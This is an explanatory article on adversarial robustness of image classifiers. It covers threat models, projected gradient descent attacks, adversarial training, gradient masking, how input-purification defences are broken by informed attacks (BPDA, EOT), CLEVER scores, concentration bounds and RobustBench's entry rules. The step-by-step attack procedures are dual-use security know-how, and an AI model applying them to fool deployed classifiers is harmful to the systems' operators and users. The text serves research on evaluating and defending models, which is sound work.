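# Intrinsic robustness of neural networks and defences that preprocess or randomise the input

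## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and attacks that follow gradients

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "panda" or "bagel". A classifier can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still mislabel most of them after changes too small for a person to notice.

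Developers have tried to fix this weakness either by training the network differently or by altering its inputs. Training can make the function the network learns resist adversarial changes, a property called intrinsic robustness. An input defence leaves the network unchanged and cleans, coarsens or randomly alters each input before it reaches the network. A test score alone does not distinguish the two approaches, because an input defence may remove the network's errors or only make them harder for the tester to find.

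### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a deep network misclassify an image. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of numbers, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct label for x, then x + δ is an adversarial example when δ is small and f predicts a class other than y for x + δ. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, reproduce two pictures that any viewer would call a bagel, though a network labels one of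 them a piano.

Such small changes can do damage because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with n even if each shift is tiny. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.03 the sum changes by about 0.92. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it helps little. In the same paper, networks trained on noisy images of handwritten digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial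 ones.

A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and how far the input may change. The limit on that change is the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. Under the l-infinity norm, distance is the largest change to any single value. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so the common budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image by up to that much at once.

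The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its full range and leave the rest unchanged, or change every value by about 2.3 levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both budgets for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and a tighter 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

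Most research assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers black-box attacks more practical and justifies the white-box assumption as a test against the worst case.

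### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For n test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\Big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it holds and as 0 otherwise. One harmful δ is enough to lose an image. The definition also presupposes that no allowed change alters what the picture really shows, which is only roughly true at 8/255. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original label, and people scored around 90% on them.

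The quantity is intractable to compute because it covers every permitted version of each image. With 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, a single image has about 10^3,780 permitted versions. Reasoning about the network's structure avoids enumerating these versions but can require enumerating the states of its units instead. Most image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but n units can give 2^n combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the search for a violating input is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The complementary question, whether a property holds for all inputs in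 a region, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Wurm (2026) sets out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Wurm also cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, exact verification stays slow on average even when random noise is added to the weights.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an estimate of the smallest harmful change to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. The proof applies to changes measured by the l1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

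These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although that many units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible on/off combinations. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge for verification tools.

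Researchers can put upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial versions of 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. Suppose a verification method also produces certificates for 350 of the remaining 500, which prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction on those images. Robust accuracy is then at least 35%. The other 150 images are undecided because the attack found no adversarial versions of them and the verification method found no proof.

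Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds, on the grounds that certificates often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. A published robust accuracy of 50% normally means that one particular attack failed on half the images. A better attack can only lower that figure, while an attack with too few steps or a badly chosen step size makes a weak network look robust.

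### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks search for δ by trying to maximise the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker uses the same method to compute the slope with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient.

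Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step: add ε to every value whose slope is positive and subtract ε from every value whose slope is negative. They named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is cheap, but it assumes that the slopes at the starting point hold good across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes each time:

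$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, L is the loss, θ is the network's weights and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the slope for each pixel value.
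3. Move each value by α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. Project the result back into the budget, and into the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, or until the label changes.

For three pixel values on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, one round might look like this:

| Original value | Permitted range | Current value | Slope of the loss | After the step | After projection |
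|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112–128 | 123 | +0.40 | 125 | 125 |
| 64 | 56–72 | 57 | −0.03 | 55 | 56 |
| 200 | 192–208 | 207 | +0.001 | 209 | 208 |

The pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as the one with a slope of 0.40, because only the sign of the slope matters. A pixel with a slope of exactly zero would not move.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Each stronger attack lowered the upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy.

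Researchers have to judge by experiment how close PGD comes to the true worst case. For a handful of images, the same group restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. The usual test today, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

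### Adversarial training

The same optimisation gives a way to change the network itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the developer solves the outer minimisation. To train the network, the developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each, and updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. Each update changes the network, so the attack has to be run afresh for every batch, which takes a lot of computation. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies the update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition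 quite holds for a ReLU network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images of digits, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger budgets, the networks overfitted to that narrow kind of perturbation and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every input when trained with PGD.

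Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255, which date from 2018 to 2024. On average they classify 87.49% of clean images correctly and have a robust accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures; against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss in clean accuracy is 7.59 points. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that reaching human performance by adding computing power would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The protection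 is also specific to the threat model used in training, since training on l-infinity perturbations gives only limited robustness under other distances.

Adversarial training is the main method for intrinsic robustness. The trained network doesn't preprocess its input or use randomness, so any robustness it has comes from its weights.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows gradients to find perturbed inputs that a model misclassifies. If such inputs exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them, the attack fails and its upper bound on robust accuracy is far too high. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences of this kind.

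A defence can make the gradient zero at an input even when a small change to that input would greatly change what the network receives. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the gradient at 119 is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. But raising the value by 2, to 121, makes the rounded value 128. The network then receives a change of 16, twice the attacker's budget of 8. An attacker who cannot use the gradient can still find such changes by other means, for instance by training a substitute network on the defended model's outputs, attacking the substitute, and trying the results on the original.

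Masking can arise by accident, when a network learns during training to make some attacks weaker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term obfuscated gradients for masking caused by a defence's design, and distinguished three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence is numerically unstable or contains an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients occur when a defence uses random numbers, so a gradient computed on one draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs many rounds of computation before producing an output, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows without limit as it is computed back through those rounds.

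Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. Their tools included a smooth stand-in for the operation without a slope (BPDA) and an average over many random draws (EOT). The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Against the one by Mądry and colleagues, the new attacks left accuracy at 47%, close to the 45.8% its designers had reported.

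## Deciding whether to measure the network or the defended system

An input defence places a step g in front of a trained classifier f, so that the system's output for an image x is f(g(x)). A tester can attack the classifier alone or the whole system, with or without taking g into account. Papers report all of these results as "robust accuracy", although the results can differ by more than 90 percentage points for the same classifier.

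### Three quantities

Bare-network accuracy is the robust accuracy of f with g taken away, so it depends only on what the network has learned.

Informed-attack accuracy is the robust accuracy of the whole system, where an input x with label y counts as correct only if f(g(x + δ)) = y for every allowed δ. The attacker knows g and searches for a δ that still causes an error after g has processed the changed input.

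Blind-attack accuracy is the whole system's accuracy against an attacker who ignores g. The attacker runs PGD or a similar attack against f to get one perturbation δ_f per image, and the tester then measures the system's accuracy on the altered images x + δ_f. Because this procedure tries only one perturbation per image, it measures ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of images. If g is deterministic, blind-attack accuracy cannot be lower than the true informed-attack accuracy, because an informed attacker could also choose δ_f.

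A one-pixel example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose f gives the wrong label whenever the pixel value it receives is 116 or more. The original value is 114, the budget is 8 levels, and g rounds to the nearest multiple of 16. An attacker who considers only f raises the pixel to 116, which f alone would mislabel, but g rounds it to 112 and the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding chooses 121, which g rounds to 128, so f gives the wrong label. The last column below gives invented results for a test set in which most images behave like this one.

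| Quantity | Value submitted | Value reaching f | Label | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | 116 | 116 | wrong | 1% |
| Whole system, blind attack | 116 | 112 | right | 90% |
| Whole system, informed attack | 121 | 128 | wrong | 2% |

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports real figures with the same pattern. Without a purifier, the classifier labelled 95.81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.04% of images attacked with PGD. With a purifier, a generative model trained to turn PGD-attacked images back into clean ones, accuracy was 92.23% on images attacked without regard to the purifier. It fell to 1.17% when the attack computed gradients through the purifier as well.

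The informed-attack figure doesn't describe f either. In the same experiments, an older purifier, which adds random noise and then removes it, averaged 40.64% accuracy under that attack. The classifier behind it scored 0.04% alone, so the difference came from the purifier and its random numbers.

### Attackers who ignore the defence

The distinction between blind and informed attackers goes back to work on detectors, which try to flag adversarial inputs instead of cleaning them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware of the detector, and a "perfect-knowledge" attacker, who knows its parameters. They intended the zero-knowledge test as a first check that any defence should pass easily. One detector caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks on handwritten digits. The perfect-knowledge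 attack evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed against the unprotected network.

Later papers presented success against the weaker attacker as a result in its own right. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to remove adversarial noise from photographs, and won a defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. They described some of their tests as "white-box", but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was the proper term, since the attacks targeted the classifier without the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

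That denoiser is a smooth network with no randomness, so its gradients were available. A defence can get a high blind-attack score without gradient masking, because the attacker leaves g out when computing the attack.

Researchers disagree about whether blind attacks are worth measuring. Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would anticipate a possible defence and try to get round it, and that many published schemes already withstand blind attacks. Collaert and colleagues reply, in effect, that full knowledge is the unrealistic assumption. Many deployed systems use classifiers whose weights are public, and an attacker may prepare images on the public copy without learning what defence the operator has placed in front of the classifier.

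This is a reasonable description of some attackers, and a later section considers attackers with limited access. But it supports only a claim about the whole system, and only while the attacker doesn't suspect a purifier. It doesn't justify attributing the 92.23% to the classifier, which scored 0.04% on its own.

### CLEVER and the term "intrinsic robustness"

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used "intrinsic" to mean independent of any attack. Researchers at the time often judged a network by how large a change a given attack needed to fool it, which mixes the network's robustness with the attack's strength. The paper's score, CLEVER, was meant to depend on the network alone. It estimates a distance within which no change to the input can alter the label. The paper did not cover detection methods.

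The calculation starts from the margin, m(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x), where c is the class that the network predicts for the original image x₀ and t is some other class. The label cannot change to t while the margin is positive. If the margin never falls faster than L per unit of distance, then

$$m(x_0+\delta)\ \ge\ m(x_0)-L\,\|\delta\|_p ,$$

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as δ is smaller than m(x₀)/L. The score for target t is therefore

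$$\epsilon_t=\min\left(\frac{m(x_0)}{L},\,R\right),\qquad L=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le R}\|\nabla m(x)\|_q ,$$

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within a distance R of the image. With a margin of 3 and a steepest slope of 10 per unit, no change smaller than 0.3 can produce class t. Repeating the calculation for every other class and taking the smallest result covers all possible errors.

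The formula is a proven guarantee if L is exact, but nobody can search every point around an ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 values. CLEVER estimates L from a sample:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the image and compute the slope of the margin at each.
2. Keep the largest slope from that batch.
3. Repeat for several hundred batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a family with a finite upper end, to the batch maxima, and use the upper end as L.

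The fitting step uses extreme value theory, which limits the distribution of the maximum of many random samples to three families. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still describes the method as an estimate based on this theory.

Underestimating L makes the score too large. Weng and colleagues checked their scores against the strongest l2 attack they had. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the attack found an adversarial change smaller than the score for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The supposed safe distance for those images was too large, though usually by a small amount. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images.

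### Goodfellow's objection and the DenseNet experiment

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and showed how to make the estimate fail completely. The example puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each input value up to the next of 255 steps. Computers store colours at about this precision, so the network behaves almost as before. But the rounding leaves a slope of zero at almost every point, so CLEVER's formula returns its maximum, R, as it would for a constant network.

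The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions that jump, as a staircase does. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, so that the function meets the theorem's conditions. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one approaches zero, and the score is again far too high. Rounding errors inside a computer can flatten slopes in the same way, and CLEVER doesn't detect when this happens.

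In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered that CLEVER is for designers who know how their own network processes its input. A designer who has added a staircase can use BPDA, which runs the real staircase on the forward pass but treats it as the identity function (which returns its input unchanged) when computing gradients. They wrote that CLEVER then evaluates the model's "intrinsic" robustness without the false security of masked gradients. "Intrinsic" now meant free of the effects of gradient masking as well as independent of any particular attack.

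They also attributed Goodfellow's concern to the black-box setting, where slopes come from comparing outputs at nearby inputs. That explanation doesn't fit the staircase example, where even the exact slope is zero at almost every point. BPDA solves that example only because the designer knows where the staircase is. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it and get a reasonable estimate, but his objection still holds for masking that nobody has noticed.

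Weng and colleagues demonstrated the method on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 random validation images and skipping any that it misclassified. They computed l2 scores for the network alone and with two input transformations. Bit-depth reduction kept only 3 of the 8 bits of each colour value, and JPEG compression used a quality setting of 75%. They chose three target classes for each image: the class the network ranked second, a random class, and the one it ranked last.

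| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by between 19% and 28%. Weng and her co-authors concluded that neither transformation increases the model's intrinsic robustness.

The method largely determines this result. When the backward pass treats g as the identity, the score uses the slope and margin of f at the transformed image. The transformation can therefore change the score only by moving the points at which the tester evaluates f. Either smaller margins or steeper slopes at the transformed images would explain the fall. The authors remarked that, with gradients similar to the original model's, "it is expected that CLEVER scores do not change too much".

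A transformation that did block small changes would get much the same score. Three-bit reduction maps every pixel value between 96 and 127 to 96. If all the values in an image lay near the middle of such a step, as 112 does, no change of up to eight levels would reach the network, so the system would be perfectly robust on that image at 8/255. If they lay at the edge of a step, raising a value from 127 to 128 would change the network's input by 32 levels. CLEVER with BPDA measures neither effect. The DenseNet scores are useful estimates of the bare network's robustness on slightly degraded images, but they don't measure how the defended system behaves under an informed attack.

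### The highest robustness any classifier could reach

Researchers in a separate line of work use "intrinsic robustness" to mean a property of the classification task. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, defined it as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a given family can reach on a data distribution. A perfect classifier would score 100%, so they considered only classifiers that misclassify at least a share α of unaltered inputs.

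Every classifier of this kind has an error region E, the set of inputs it mislabels. An attacker can succeed on any image within distance ε of E. The limit therefore depends on how small that enlarged region, E_ε, can be:

$$\text{intrinsic robustness}=1-\min_{E:\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha}\ \mu(E_\varepsilon),$$

where μ(E) is the probability that an image drawn from the data falls in E. In some mathematical spaces, such as high-dimensional spheres, even a tiny region lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If photographs behaved in the same way, a 5% error rate would make robustness impossible for every classifier, however its developers trained it.

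Mahloujifar and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 doesn't behave like that. At α = 5% and a budget of 8/255, their search found a region that held 5.94% of test images and only 18.13% when enlarged by that budget. A classifier with about 82% robust accuracy could therefore exist, although nobody may know how to train it. When they raised α to match the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network, the limit was about 71%, while the network had achieved 47%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a better search and raised the 82% estimate to more than 93.7%. Apart from sampling error, a better search can only raise such estimates, because each one comes from the best region found so far.

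Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that these regions are defined without regard to what the images show. The most compact error region might consist of clear images that no trained network would get wrong, whereas real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous ones. They measured ambiguity using labels that several people had given each CIFAR-10 test image. Their scale runs from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. The images that leading robust models misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images.

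Zhang and Evans then searched only for regions with an average of at least 0.17. For classifiers with at least 8% error on clean images, the estimated limit fell from 90% to about 82%. The best trained model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%. The best in Bunzel's collection has since reached 75.28%. The 82% limit doesn't strictly apply to that model, because its clean error is 6.4%, which is below 8%.

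This limit describes the data and the family of classifiers rather than any particular network. The family includes every function from images to labels that makes enough errors, so the limit doesn't distinguish a network alone from one behind a fixed preprocessing step.

### Naming what a figure describes

Papers have called attacks that ignore g zero-knowledge, oblivious, preprocessor-blind and even white-box. *Purify++* (2023) calls them "gray-box" and notes that they also count as a kind of black-box attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) argue in *SoK* that threat models in this field are hard to compare because there is no formal account of what attackers know.

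A robust accuracy reported "under AutoAttack" can come from a blind attack, which is computed on the network without its defence. In one set of tests, *Purify++* ran the standard version of AutoAttack on the raw classifier, then passed the resulting images to the purifier.

A published result should include a description of the system that was measured. For an attack, this means stating which function the attacker used to find the adversarial images, which function classified them, and the attack budget. Collaert's results would then be reported as 0.04% accuracy for the classifier attacked alone, 92.23% for the classifier with the purifier on images made to fool the classifier alone, and 1.17% for the classifier and purifier attacked together.

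What to test depends on the claim. To find out whether training has made a network robust, a tester should remove g and attack the network f directly. To support a claim that a deployed system resists attackers who know its design, the tester has to attack the full system f(g(x)).

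## Deciding which models a standard test can accept

A standard test applies the same attack to every model so that the scores are comparable. RobustBench uses AutoAttack and accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients with respect to the input, a fully deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop at inference. The forward pass is the computation that turns an input into a prediction, including any preprocessing. Croce and colleagues set these conditions to exclude defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

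### Gradients that an attack can follow

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, and a gradient of zero gives them no direction in which to change the input. The first condition therefore excludes defences that coarsen the input, such as thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018. This encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, using more ones for higher values. With ten digits, 0.48 and 0.49 both become four ones and six zeros, so the gradient there is zero, as it is with rounding.

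A tester could use attacks that need only the model's outputs, but Croce and colleagues note that these perform worse than gradient-based attacks. The other option is BPDA, using smooth ramps in place of the steps of the thermometer encoding. A different defence would need a different substitute, which makes BPDA hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defence that relied only on zero gradients and achieved competitive robustness.

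This condition does not rule out preprocessing as such. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where J_g(x) is a table showing how much each output value of g changes when each input value changes. For rounding, every entry in the table is zero at almost every point, so the product is zero whatever the network does. For a blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours, the relevant entries are one third and the gradient passes through. A smooth, deterministic filter can therefore meet all three conditions, and AutoAttack treats it as one more layer of the network.

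A filter can meet the conditions and still be a weak defence. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges sharp. The attack, a version of PGD with a budget of about 8/255, could follow gradients through the filter. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% without the filter and 1.0% with it.

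### The same answer every time

The second condition excludes randomised defences. ME-Net, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. An attack on ME-Net needs EoT to average gradients over many random deletions, and BPDA if the reconstruction step has no usable gradient.

Random draws add noise to an attacker's estimate of the gradient, whether the attacker computes it directly or infers it from the model's outputs. This noise makes standard attacks much less effective. EoT is the usual remedy, but it is not always enough, and Croce and colleagues cite adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues from 2020 as evidence.

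Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means. Suppose a randomised system gives the right label in 70% of runs under the most harmful allowed change to an image. A tester who runs the system once has a 70% chance of counting the image as correct, but an attacker who can submit the same changed image ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one wrong answer. The definition of robust accuracy for a deterministic classifier does not specify which probability to report. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness, but no single attack and scoring rule covers every way of using it.

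### No search at inference

The third condition excludes defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given an input x, the defence searches for the generated image closest to it and passes that image to the classifier:

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,\qquad g(x)=G(z^{*}).$$

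The search takes many steps of gradient descent, and to attack the whole system with PGD, a tester would have to compute gradients back through all of them at every step of the attack. Croce and colleagues describe this as very difficult or extremely computationally demanding. Testers usually write special losses for such a defence instead. Against Defense-GAN, for example, one term of the loss could favour generated images that the classifier mislabels, and another could keep those images close to an allowed input, so that the defence's search would be likely to find them.

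It is not always clear what counts as an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues list a model by Kang and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a robust accuracy of 64.20%. Part of that model is a neural ODE, a differential equation that a numerical solver solves step by step for each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) classes the same design as a defence that adapts at inference, because its iterative layers make inference an optimisation process. Francesco Croce was the first author of both papers.

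### Reliable scores or open entry

The conditions identify models for which AutoAttack usually gives an accurate score. An excluded defence may still be robust. Croce and colleagues wrote that defences outside the conditions often only make gradient-based attacks harder. They acknowledged that leaving these defences out could bias the leaderboard, but considered reliable scores more important than accepting every defence. No standard evaluation worked well across the excluded techniques, so each one would have needed a slow attack designed for it.

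An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about all kinds of defences and relied on volunteers to test them with adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues valued the project but found that volunteers did not test the defences often enough, so the site no longer gave a full picture of the field.

RobustBench does not restrict submissions of verifiably robust models, according to its website. In the project's documentation, Croce and colleagues say that defences that don't meet its conditions rarely improve robustness, but they exempt defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the model's predictions. The validity of a certificate does not depend on whether an attack can find errors.

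The project has not said how far this exception extends. The website's example of an accepted model is an ordinary deterministic network, trained so that a verification method can prove its robustness. The rules still require new entries to meet all three conditions. It is therefore unclear whether the project would accept a randomised classifier with a certificate, even though the general criticism does not apply to it. AutoAttack would in any case be the wrong way to check the certificate.

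Croce, Gowal and colleagues warned that the conditions for entry "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". Researchers have less reason to work on a design that cannot appear on the main leaderboard, and a leaderboard that admits mostly one kind of model can make that kind look like the only one that works. When Croce and colleagues analysed their collection, the best entries all used variants of adversarial training with PGD. This could mean that adversarial training works best, that the conditions exclude its rivals, or both.

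Croce, Gowal and colleagues also found evidence in favour of the restrictions. They tested nine defences that optimise at inference, and the robust accuracy reported for each was too high. They still regarded the approach as promising and published advice on how to test it.

The RobustBench paper presented the conditions as temporary. It promised that they would be lifted if reliable standard tests for the excluded kinds of defence became available, and named defences that adapt at inference as a possible next step. In May 2026, the RobustBench package page still listed the same three conditions.

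### Noise and a filter at the top of the table

A serious new defence by Stalder and colleagues illustrates how the conditions apply. Their preprint appeared in June 2026 and was also a paper at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They combine adversarial training with a preprocessor that adds Gaussian noise to every colour value and then applies a bilateral filter many times. They report that the combination ranks second on AutoAttack and third overall compared with the models on RobustBench.

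The filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q:

$$g(x)_p=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q}x_q\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x_p-x_q|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\Big).$$

The first exponential gives less weight to distant pixels, and the second gives less weight to pixels of a different colour. W_p makes the weights add up to one. Pixels on opposite sides of an edge differ in colour, so the filter hardly mixes them.

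Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering protect against differently shaped regions of misclassified images. A filter shrinks the attacker's change, so it works best when the nearest misclassified images lie close to the limit on how much the attacker may alter the image. Noise pushes the altered image in a random direction, so it works best when the misclassified images form a thin strand, because the push is likely to land outside it. Their proofs assume an idealised filter that leaves every natural image unchanged, and they acknowledge that no real filter does this.

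The filter is smooth, so the system can meet the condition on gradients. It also seems to meet the condition on optimisation, because it applies a fixed formula a fixed number of times and does not search for a best answer. The noise breaks the remaining condition, because the preprocessor adds it at inference as well as during training. RobustBench's rules would therefore exclude the model, and its ranks come from comparing the paper's own test results with the leaderboard. The noise is also large. Its variance of 0.032 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to a typical change of about 46 levels out of 255 in each colour value before filtering, compared with an attack budget of 8.

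The networks were tested with both standard AutoAttack and a version that uses EoT. In the table below, each network's name gives its depth and width, and the brackets show the number of filter passes during training and at inference.

| Network and preprocessor | AutoAttack, no preprocessor | AutoAttack, with preprocessor | AutoAttack with EoT, with preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 (10/50) | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
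| WRN-28-10 (10/50) | 61.60% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WRN-28-10 (20/80) | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.20% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training (20/80) | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.90% |
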